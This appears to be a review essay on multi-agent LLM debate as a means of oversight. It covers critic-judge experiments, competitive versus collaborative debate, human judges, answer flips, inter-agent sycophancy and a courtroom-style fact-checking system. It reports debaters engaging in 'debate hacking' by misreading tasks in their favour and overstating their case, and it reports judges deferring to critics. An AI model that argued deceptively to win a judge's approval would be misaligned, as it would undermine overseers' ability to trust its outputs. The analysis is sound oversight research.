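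The gpt-oss result in mathematics looks less favourable when compared with the "solution only" column. The judge scored highest when it was given no speeches. Debate barely changed that score, while consultancy lowered it by nearly seven points, so debate's lead over consultancy reflects the harm done by one-sided advocacy. Full debate beat the solution alone by more than a point in only four of the eight rows.

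Later speeches added little. Full debate and the first critique alone usually scored within two points of each other, except for a five-point loss for the smallest judge in mathematics. For labelling answers, one independent critique works about as well as a full debate, with less computation.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains on code, since hearing two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap. A stricter control would have the judge itself check the solution several times and take a vote among its verdicts.

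### Whether the judge checks the critic

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. On the code and logic tasks, both conditions held for the three pairs that improved, and neither held for the two that didn't.

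They tested the second condition by reviewing transcripts in which the judge reached a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of these cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate nearly always did their own checking, with or without a critic. Since the two conditions failed together, five pairs can't show whether either is enough by itself.

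A more worrying result in the June post is that the larger Qwen judge's recall on code, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues describe this as probable rubber-stamping. That goes a little too far, because a judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0, and this one followed a wrong critic only about 53% of the time. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, where any judge would do worse.

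Still, in every pair that improved on code or logic, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A developer could have used the critic's verdicts without a judge and gotten almost the same result. The reason to keep a judge is to catch a critic that misleads, but this experiment gave the critics no incentive to mislead.

### Two objections from readers

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned the use of F1, which favours judges that give both verdicts about equally often. If half the solutions are right and two judges guess at random, a judge that accepts half of them has an expected macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% gets about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, so it could score lower on this measure even if the judges were equally good at spotting errors.

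In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random guessing would score at each format's actual acceptance rate. For the larger Qwen pair on code, that score was 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy, a difference of about one point, which can't explain a 14-point gap. They also used Youden's J, which adds the shares of right solutions accepted and wrong solutions rejected, then subtracts 1. Random guessing scores zero on average, however often the judge accepts. Debate's lead remained significant in the same five rows. These results settle the objection about chance. The balanced-accuracy figures in the table also come from this reply.

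The same commenter objected that a critic free to agree makes this a "scaffolded grader" and that research on oversight should test adversarial debate. The researchers accepted the description and argued that open consultancy is the fairer baseline. They also said they want to train models on both kinds of debate. In the version they propose, debaters gain or lose reward when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a right answer and lose reward when they agree on a wrong one. The objection holds for now, because an experiment with cooperative critics can't show whether a weak judge would resist a dishonest critic.

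Another reader pointed out that a critic and judge from the same model family may miss the same errors. The researchers thought this likely and promised to test across families.

### Competing or collaborating

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared different goals for the debaters. In competitive debate, they defend opposite positions and try to persuade the judge. In consensus-seeking debate, they revise their positions towards agreement. In collaborative debate, they supply missing evidence, concede good points and state possible flaws in their own claims. The judge runs on the same model as the first debater, so this experiment tests the effect of the debaters' goals more than a judge's ability to supervise a stronger model.

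The agents had to say whether responses written by GPT-4 contained errors. The scores are F2, averaged over three tasks and ten runs. With precision P (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall R (the share of real errors that the judge reports),

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

This gives more weight to recall.

| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
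|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate performed far worse than a single model. In the transcripts, debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour and overstated their case, which Chen and colleagues call "debate hacking". Collaborative debate beat the better single model by two to three points in three comparisons and trailed it in another, where GPT-4o-mini had a much weaker partner. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, it also outscored repeated sampling from either model at a matched number of tokens.

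F2 exaggerates the gap because a judge can raise its score by reporting errors freely. In a separate single run, GPT-4o-mini's scores on one task imply that it caught 98% of the errors with a precision of 66%. It would get about the same result by flagging nearly every response if two thirds of them had errors. In that run, collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 30 points higher than competitive debate on F2 and 16 points higher on F1. The lead is still large, but part of it comes from reporting errors more readily.

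Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a game-theoretic model. A competitive debater gains whenever the judge picks its side, whether or not that side is correct, so both debaters may settle into sending messages that carry no information about the answer. An ideal judge would ignore these messages and do no better than without a debate. This proves that competition does not guarantee improvement, which is compatible with the gains that Khan and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also claim that collaboration ranks above competition, but this follows partly from their definitions, since they measure competition by its worst stable outcome and collaboration by its best.

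Besides changing the debaters' goals, the collaborative version also verifies quotations and skips the debate when the first answers agree. Adding the same skip to competitive debate raised its score, but the collaborative version still scored higher.

The main difficulty for oversight is that an instruction to be truthful works only on a model that follows it. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to expose each other's lies because a supervisor may not be able to trust them to be honest.

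### When people are the judges

The experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. It recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judged factual claims about the disease, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant for three rounds and judged again. Both formats had access to reference sources. These are the percentages of correct judgements:

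| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. People in the mainstream group switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates.

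The consultants did the most damage when they were wrong and the judge had started out right. Only 49.3% of those judges kept their correct answer, and among people with mainstream views, only 39.5% did.

Consultants in this study were wrong about half the time. The reported counts imply that people reached the right answer in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. If those rates held, a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would match debate's 70.1% accuracy, and a more accurate consultant would exceed it. The rates might not hold, because a consultant that chooses its own answer will make its mistakes on harder claims.

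Debate also improved people's confidence judgements compared with consultancy. Judges' Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so judges did worse after consultancy than if they had always answered 50%.

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, studied people who read a finished debate together with the system's verdict. Their system, ED2D, has two teams of agents argue over a claim using evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of model judges decides. It labelled 349 of 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes correctly (78%). The researchers then showed claims to 200 people. Half saw only claims that ED2D had got right, and half saw only claims that it had got wrong. Within each half, different groups of 25 read different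 explanations. The table gives the percentage of claims that people labelled correctly:

| What people read | False claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 63.6 | 59.6 | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| ED2D's verdict and debate | 80.4 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 52.0 |
| Snopes fact-check | 85.6 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 82.8 |
| Both | 88.0 | 68.0 | 92.4 | 75.6 |

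People were less accurate after reading a wrong verdict than after reading nothing. Adding one beside a correct fact-check lowered accuracy on false claims from 81.2% to 68.0%. The agents had argued both sides, but that didn't protect readers from the system's mistakes.

Weighting these results by how often ED2D was right suggests a net benefit. People who read its output would label about 73% of false claims correctly, up from 63%, and about 74% of true ones, up from 68%. Both figures are below ED2D's own accuracy, so people would do slightly better on average by copying its verdict.

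Han and colleagues did not test either the verdict or the debate on its own, so people may simply have trusted the verdict. Those who had seen only correct output did keep some benefit afterwards. On new claims shown without an explanation, they scored 75.9%, compared with 66.9% for people who had never read one. People who had read wrong verdicts were not given this follow-up test.

### When nobody can check the answer

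All the experiments so far needed an answer key to measure the judge. Many decisions an overseer might want help with, such as which research to fund, have no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers. It has 92 pairs of model-written research proposals, and the model being tested has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred.

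Four of the researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards. The measure compared researchers from different pairs, so the rise doesn't just reflect partners persuading each other, although some of it comes from excluding less confident judgements. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

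Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. On these clearer cases, they estimate that another researcher's scores would match the label 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance.

The test measures only which proposal the researchers preferred, so it can't show which would have produced better research. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post also doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

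Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small gaps between models mean little.

Baig and colleagues asked each model to judge the proposals on its own, without a debate. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but hardly any model has done detectably better than guessing on these proposals. A critic might still point out a misread proposal or a flawed experiment.

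## What transcripts show agents changing

Comparing a system's accuracy before and after a debate shows only the net change. Accuracy can stay the same because no agent changed its answer, or because as many agents abandoned right answers as corrected wrong ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers record each agent's answer in every round and count the changes, or flips, in each direction.

The balance depends on how accurate the agents are at the start. If a share p of the first answers is right, and agents abandon right answers at a rate a and correct wrong ones at a rate b, accuracy changes by

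(1 − p)b − pa.

If agents that are right 80% of the time correct 30% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones, their accuracy falls to 78%, because they started with four right answers for every wrong one.

### Three agents with the same documents

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that judged whether documents support a claim. All three read the same claim and documents. A sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. Each gave a verdict, a confidence level and its reasons. In the second round, each read the first-round arguments and could revise its verdict. A fixed program then adopted any verdict that two agents shared. Ji ran 1,950 examples from six datasets, each in all six possible speaking orders.

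Ji distinguishes two possible effects of a second round. In evidence expansion, the agents add evidence or an inference that the first round lacked. In recalibration, they apply a different threshold to the same evidence, for instance by demanding stronger support before they call a claim grounded. The documents did not change in this experiment, so only a new inference could count as expansion.

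To measure novelty, a program turned each argument into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then computed the distance between second-round arguments and first-round ones. A distance of zero means the program detected no difference. Across about 61,000 observations, the median distance was 0.068, and only one argument in twenty exceeded 0.347. Second-round arguments were closer to what the other agents had written (0.088) than to the agent's own first argument (0.145). Agents may have borrowed from each other, but two other agents also provide more text to match.

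Ji concludes that the panel mostly recalibrates. The novelty scores are consistent with this, but much of the other evidence comes from comparing the panel with a single agent that ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini:

| Dataset | GPT-5 mini alone | Panel | Difference | Panel, worst to best speaking order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 | 84.0–86.0 |
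| Composed (four claims joined together) | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 | 49.0–52.5 |
| RAGTruth (answers written from retrieved text) | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 | 65.2–66.8 |
| HaluEval (question answering) | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 | 81.6–84.0 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 | 78.4–82.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 | 73.2–81.2 |

Ji calls this mismatch the study's largest limitation. On VitaminC, the panel recognised 76.4% of the supported claims and GPT-5 mini 58.4%, so the panel seems more willing to call a claim supported. But a single GPT-5.5 agent might have been just as willing without any debate. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model that scored 90.9% on VitaminC, the panel's gain of 8.5 points became a loss of 1.3. These figures imply that the panel scored 89.6% in that comparison rather than 85.3%, so the panel or its examples must have changed too.

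The flip counts also don't show agents changing their minds between rounds, because they describe differences between GPT-5 mini and the panel. The changed label was correct in 54.3% of cases on RAGTruth, 50.2% on Composed and 29.6% on WiCE. The unit being counted is also unclear. Ji counts 3,792 changed labels on RAGTruth, but 500 examples in six orders give only 3,000 panel verdicts, so the total probably includes individual agents' verdicts or additional runs.

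One test kept the model fixed and changed what the agents could read. On WiCE, the panel scored 83.6% when agents saw the full history of the previous round and 78.8% when they didn't. This is better evidence about discussion than the main comparison, and it suggests that discussion helped, even though the typical second-round argument added little new.

Confidence was a poor guide to which agent was right. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with the same agent's first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with correctness. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 60.6% of the time in the second round, up from 53.5% in the first. Agents that reported at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than agents that reported 60% to 70%.

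The first speaker tended to pull the panel towards its own bias. Panels rejected more claims when the sceptic spoke first and accepted more when the advocate did. The effect was largest on SciFact, where the best speaking order scored 8 points above the worst and almost matched GPT-5 mini. On the other datasets, the spread was at most 4 points, closer to the negligible order effect that Yoa and colleagues found.

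The three roles differed less than their names suggest. On WiCE, the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.93 with the domain expert's and 0.29 with the sceptic's. Because two matching votes settled the verdict, the advocate and domain expert could outvote the sceptic, the one agent that made different mistakes. Rewriting the roles' prompts helped only a little. The best rewrite raised accuracy on 120 new examples from 53.3% to 59.2%, entirely by turning seven abstentions into correct verdicts. Another 49 examples stayed wrong under every prompt that Ji tried.

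### What a novelty score can miss

A low novelty score doesn't show that an argument was useless. In the Ostrey library debate, C might reply that the council minutes predate the budget cuts. That reply reuses words and topics from the first round, but it could settle the case. Programs that measure similarity in this way are also poor at detecting negation, so "the minutes support this" and "the minutes do not support this" may be rated nearly identical.

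Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, tested a related measure on eight-turn debates among four models. For each claim, a program found the most similar earlier claim in the same debate. Lai compared the similarity scores with human labels for 200 pairs of claims and found that they only weakly predicted whether a pair was a repetition, although repetition was more common among the highest-scoring pairs. The measure can't distinguish a repeated point from a rebuttal or refinement of it. It is more useful for comparing whole debates, and debates with more overlap tended to get lower quality ratings from another model.

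In Ji's transcripts, arguments with more new material were somewhat less likely to be right, perhaps because agents introduced more of it when a case was difficult.

Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) describe three agents that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give mutually exclusive explanations of how it works. After one round of debate on medical exam questions, contradictions between agreeing agents fell from 10.4% of matched reasoning steps to 3.5%, and the similarity of their reasoning fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787. The drop in contradictions is uncertain because 15% of the questions were left out when no two agents agreed after the debate. Under the worst assumptions about those questions, contradictions would have risen.

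Whether later rounds help depends on the task. In the *When Order Matters* (2026) pilot on 50 graduate-level science questions, accuracy and agreement rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents judged whether search results were relevant to a query. A second round corrected some easy mistakes, but further rounds pushed ambiguous cases towards a false consensus. Quality kept rising across rounds in the creative-writing debates of *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), whereas Choi and colleagues' martingale predicts flat accuracy for factual questions.

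### Right answers that agents abandon

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked agents' answers through two rounds of debate. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and tested each group on 100 questions per dataset with five random seeds. Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent in the group shared it.

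Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of group and test, including all ten on commonsense questions. These are the changes in percentage points for six of the groups:

| Group | Commonsense questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
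| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |

The largest losses, 8 to 12 points, were all in groups without GPT-4o-mini, although a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents lost 7.0 points on MMLU. When two of the three agents were GPT-4o-mini, the largest loss was 2.2 points, about the size of the standard errors, though Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can do harm even when strong agents outnumber weak ones. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce the harmful flips.

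A model may change its answer just because it is asked again, so a change after reading other agents' answers doesn't prove that those agents caused it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed. Starting from the same first answer, each agent answered again under three conditions. Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they saw nothing from the others, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning. A study that counted only the last figure would attribute to the discussion many changes that might have happened without it. The rate of change when agents saw nothing from the others varies widely between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

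Hao and colleagues then looked at agents that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. After seeing the others' answers, 29.3% of these agents adopted one. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In about half of the cases where such an agent was wrong, no other agent had the right answer, so switching could not help. When another agent did have it, agents were almost 9 percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer than to give one up, after Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many other agents agreed with each one.

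Reading the others' reasoning raised the average agent's accuracy on the disputed questions to 45.9%, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote on the full set of 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Discussion corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. Each agent read the others only once, so the experiment did not test longer debates.

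Reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues selected cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it appeared alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash resisted the generic text, but it too was more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the false explanation came with it.

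### Sycophancy between agents

Sycophancy usually means that a model agrees with a user to please them. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, apply the term to agents that give way to each other. They ran five-round debates on commonsense questions and MMLU-Pro between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B or a mixture of both. Their "disagreement collapse rate" covers debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. It is the share of these that ended without all the agents agreeing on the right answer or, if there was a judge, without a correct verdict.

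Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the transcripts and rated sycophancy from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the debate set-ups, debaters' sycophancy ratings correlated at 0.902 with how often they abandoned right answers in a disagreement. Judges' ratings correlated at 0.639 with wrong verdicts.

Yao and colleagues infer that sycophancy causes the collapse, but their measures of sycophancy and collapse overlap. The sycophancy rating is based on whether an agent changed its response to match the others without independent reasoning, so an agent that switches to a peer's wrong answer will tend to score high on both. An agent that was sincerely persuaded by a bad argument might get the same scores.

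Changing the agents' prompts gives more direct evidence. Yao and colleagues wrote eight personas for debaters, from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first to a "peacemaker" told to please the others. Groups made up entirely of peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best groups often mixed peacemakers with troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points. This gap overstates what a designer could expect to gain, because the best of dozens of combinations will look good partly by luck. Judges' accuracy hardly changed across the eight personas.

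In these experiments, adding a Qwen judge raised accuracy by 1.6 to 6.5 points with two debaters, who have no majority when they disagree, and by 0.5 to 1.9 points with three. With two Qwen debaters on commonsense questions, the judge cut the collapse rate from 81.7% to 41.3%. Part of that drop occurs because a debate without a judge counts as collapsed if the agents remain split. Picking at random between one right and one wrong answer would give a collapse rate of 50%, so the judge was only moderately better than chance on these questions.

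### Logic puzzles

Debate produced much larger gains in Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* The agents solved puzzles in which they had to work out from characters' statements who was a knight (always tells the truth), a knave (always lies) or a spy (may do either). Three agents first proposed a full solution, then discussed one character at a time and could revise that character's role after each discussion. Finally, they voted on each role separately, and a supervisor such as GPT-5 broke ties.

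| Characters in the puzzle | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

The vote exaggerates the improvement because it started well below the average agent, probably because choosing each role separately can produce a solution that no agent proposed. The average agent still gained 22 to 42 points. This fits the prediction that discussion helps most when a solution is easier to check than to find, since anyone can test a proposed set of roles against the statements. But the discussion also made agents revisit the puzzle one character at a time, and some of the gain may come from those extra steps. Wu and colleagues didn't have a single agent do the same without peers.

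Agents usually stayed with a wrong majority. An agent that started a round in a correct majority finished it with the right role more than 97% of the time. An agent that started in a wrong majority corrected itself in only 3.6% of cases with the weakest model and 34.4% with the strongest. These corrections had the strongest positive association with the share of roles that the group finally got right. Showing agents each other's confidence, letting them choose the order of discussion or adding a second pass made little difference.

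### Disagreement without a change of mind

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 opinion questions with no right answer. Committees of two or three models, from one family or several, answered separately and then replied to each other. With each reply, a model also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer. Qian varied the tone by telling models to seek common ground, telling them to test each position hard, or giving them neither instruction.

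The tone of the instructions greatly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but the models rarely changed their answers. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. An outside model that read the replies without seeing these labels mostly gave the same ratings. In two-member committees, models switched their own answer in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Across all the committees, a model's last answer matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

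In another experiment, Qian secretly told one model to oppose the message it was answering. The other model then reported mild disagreement much more often (76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%), but switched its answer only slightly more often (7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%).

These rates are far below the 37% that Hao and colleagues saw without any discussion, but the two studies selected very different questions. Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents disagreed. Qian's models already agreed strongly with most messages when they had no instruction about tone, so they had less reason to switch. Because Qian's questions had no right answers, the study also can't show whether keeping an opinion was stubborn or sensible.

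A model can keep its answer but rate its reasons lower after reading a peer's argument. Qian asked two of the models to rate their own earlier statement from 1 to 7 after reading either a peer's argument or neutral filler. When the two sides mildly disagreed, one model's ratings averaged 5.81 after the argument and 6.74 after the filler, while the other's barely differed.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

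A transcript may show an agent reading an objection, working through it and changing its answer. The agent may have settled on the new answer before it wrote anything, so the transcript alone doesn't show that the reasoning led to the change.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which an agent changed its answer after reading its peers' messages, using three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model the same messages again and forced it to answer without writing any reasoning. The forced answer matched the one the agent had switched to in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. Among agents that changed their answers after reconsidering alone, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

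In many of these debates, then, the written reasoning probably justified a choice the model was already inclined to make. The reasoning may have mattered more in the remaining third to half of cases, where the forced answer was different. Larger models that reason at length before replying could behave differently.

The reasoning that agents read seems to matter more than the reasoning they write. Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either a peer's final answer or the peer's reasoning with the final-answer line removed. The reasoning moved Qwen towards the peer's answer about twice as strongly as the final answer did. An explanation often gives away its conclusion, though, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. The models also gave the same text much more weight when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer, so part of a message's influence didn't depend on its content.

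Reading one another's messages made the agents' errors more alike. After three rounds, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that had reconsidered alone, while the group's vote was at most 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. On questions that began with a disagreement, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone. A judge that treats the agents' final agreement as three separate opinions will overestimate the support for their answer. The answers they gave before reading each other's messages better indicate how many of them reached that answer separately.

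## Whole systems compared with a single model

A judge or a search step may improve a debate while the whole system still does worse than a single model that reads the same documents. Few papers compare the two with other conditions equal. In the Tool-MAD tests, for instance, the single agent could search only Wikipedia while the debaters could also search the web, and Ji compared a panel with an agent that ran on a different model.

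### A courtroom for checking claims

Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*, put judges, a moderator and repeated searches into one system, PROClaim. It checks claims about COVID-19 against abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research:

1. A model splits the claim into premises that can be tested separately.
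2. The program searches for each premise, then runs one query for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence. Each side sees what the other found.
3. A model decides which items are admissible.
4. One counsel argues for the claim and another against it. In every round, each names a gap in its evidence, searches again, argues and scores its own performance. Either may ask to call an expert witness, and a critic scores both sides.
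5. The debate ends after at most ten rounds. It ends sooner if the counsels' scores stop changing, new evidence dries up, or the critic or presiding judge thinks it has gone far enough.
6. The counsels swap sides and debate again.
7. Three judges, each a different model, read the record of both debates and vote "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive".

The admissibility weight in step 3 is

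w = relevance × credibility,

with both scores between 0 and 1. The system admits an item above 0.5, marks it as disputed between 0.1 and 0.5, and discards it below that. In the Ostrey example, council minutes with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.9 would get 0.81 and enter the debate. A newspaper column with the same relevance but a credibility of 0.4 would get 0.36 and count as disputed.

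The repeated searches in step 4 are called progressive retrieval. Each query combines the last four messages, the gap that the counsel has just named and any need left over from its last self-assessment. The presiding judge then tightens the wording. A novelty filter compares each result d with everything already in the pool:

novelty(d) = 1 − (highest similarity between d and any item in the pool).

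The filter rejects results below 0.20 as near-duplicates. Like other filters for repeated material, it can discard independent confirmation, such as a second trial whose abstract resembles that of the first.

### One call against the whole court

Chowdhury and colleagues tested PROClaim on 120 claims. They compared it with ordinary debate, with two agents and a judge, and with single calls to two models given retrieved documents. Rows beginning with "without" are ablations.

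| System | Claims right | Accuracy | Items of evidence | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5-mini call | 103 | 85.8% | 19.3 | – |
| PROClaim | 98 | 81.7% | 67.5 | 210,900 |
| Without self-assessment | 97 | 80.8% | 81.5 | 247,300 |
| One DeepSeek-V3.2 call | 96 | 80.0% | 18.5 | – |
| With one judge instead of three | 94 | 78.3% | 68.8 | 195,900 |
| Without swapping sides | 93 | 77.5% | 54.0 | 147,300 |
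| Without progressive retrieval | 89 | 74.2% | 37.5 | 188,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 86 | 71.7% | 12.1 | 18,900 |

The paper's headline result is the 10-point lead over ordinary debate. But ordinary debate had far less evidence (another table in the paper lists its pool as only 5.0 items), and both single calls also beat it. GPT-5-mini's five-claim lead over PROClaim could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the court makes answers worse. Still, PROClaim used 211,000 tokens per claim with no measurable gain in accuracy over one call.

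GPT-5-mini, the model that did best alone, is also part of PROClaim, where it serves as one of the counsels and never as a judge. In both debates it argued for whichever side it was given. Making it a judge, or taking a vote over several of its answers, would be an easy way to test whether the court adds anything.

Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call lacks "Deliberative Traceability and Adversarial Robustness". PROClaim records the evidence and its weights, both debates, the critic's scores and an opinion from each judge. This helps if someone has to defend or contest a verdict. But a single model can also list its sources and give reasons, and they don't test whether reviewers catch more errors with the longer record. In their worked example, checking one claim about heart damage took 441,109 tokens and produced a pool of 124 documents, which few reviewers would read.

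The argument about robustness is weaker. GPT-5-mini was told to argue each side of the heart-damage claim, and did so plausibly. Chowdhury and colleagues infer from this that single calls are sensitive to framing, but it is weak evidence about how the model responds when asked for a neutral verdict.

They also argue that the debate helps to show when a verdict is unreliable. The confidence score starts from

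0.8 × (share of judges in the majority) + 0.3 × (the judges' average quality score, from 0 to 1),

and is then adjusted for consistency after the swap and for the winning side's self-assessment. According to the paper, this keeps very high confidence out of reach when the judges disagree. Yet in the worked example they split two to one, and the final confidence was 90.2%. The evidence that the scores are well calibrated comes from 118 verdicts, of which 95.8% were right. Average confidence on those was about 94%. If a system that is right 81.7% of the time were equally confident, it would overstate its reliability by 12 points.

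### Three runs and a generous default

The 81.7% comes from a majority vote over three complete runs, which individually scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. If the token figure is for one run, the scored verdict took about 633,000 tokens across all three.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the spread to chance events in a long chain of model calls, but the totals suggest a more systematic cause. At least one run was right on 115 claims and the vote was right on 98, so exactly one run was right on the other 17. The first run got only six claims wrong, and every run got five of those wrong, so the first run must have been the one that was right on at least 16 of the 17. Random variation would have divided these claims more evenly among the runs. The first run may have differed from the others in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

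At least one run was right on 95.8% of claims, and the paper also treats this figure as a ceiling the system could reach, above GPT-5-mini's 85.8%. Reaching it would require knowing which run was right. Even three coin tosses would include the right answer 87.5% of the time.

Another complication is that the scoring counts an "inconclusive" verdict as "supported". Chowdhury and colleagues compare this with the presumption of innocence, where a claim stands unless the other side refutes it. The rule suits this test because they had removed all claims labelled as lacking enough information, and because one of the judges often answered "inconclusive" when a claim was true. It would be risky in real use. If a search for the Ostrey library found nothing useful and the judge rightly answered "inconclusive", the system would label a false claim as supported.

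### What the ablations can separate

Without progressive retrieval, the system got nine fewer claims right, the largest drop in any ablation. But that run also removed the early-stopping rules and the link between self-assessment and searching, and it limited each debate to three rounds instead of ten. It still averaged more rounds than the full system, 6.00 against 5.47. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to weaker evidence, but two debates of three rounds each would give exactly 6.00 if none could stop early. The nine-claim drop is therefore the combined effect of all these changes.

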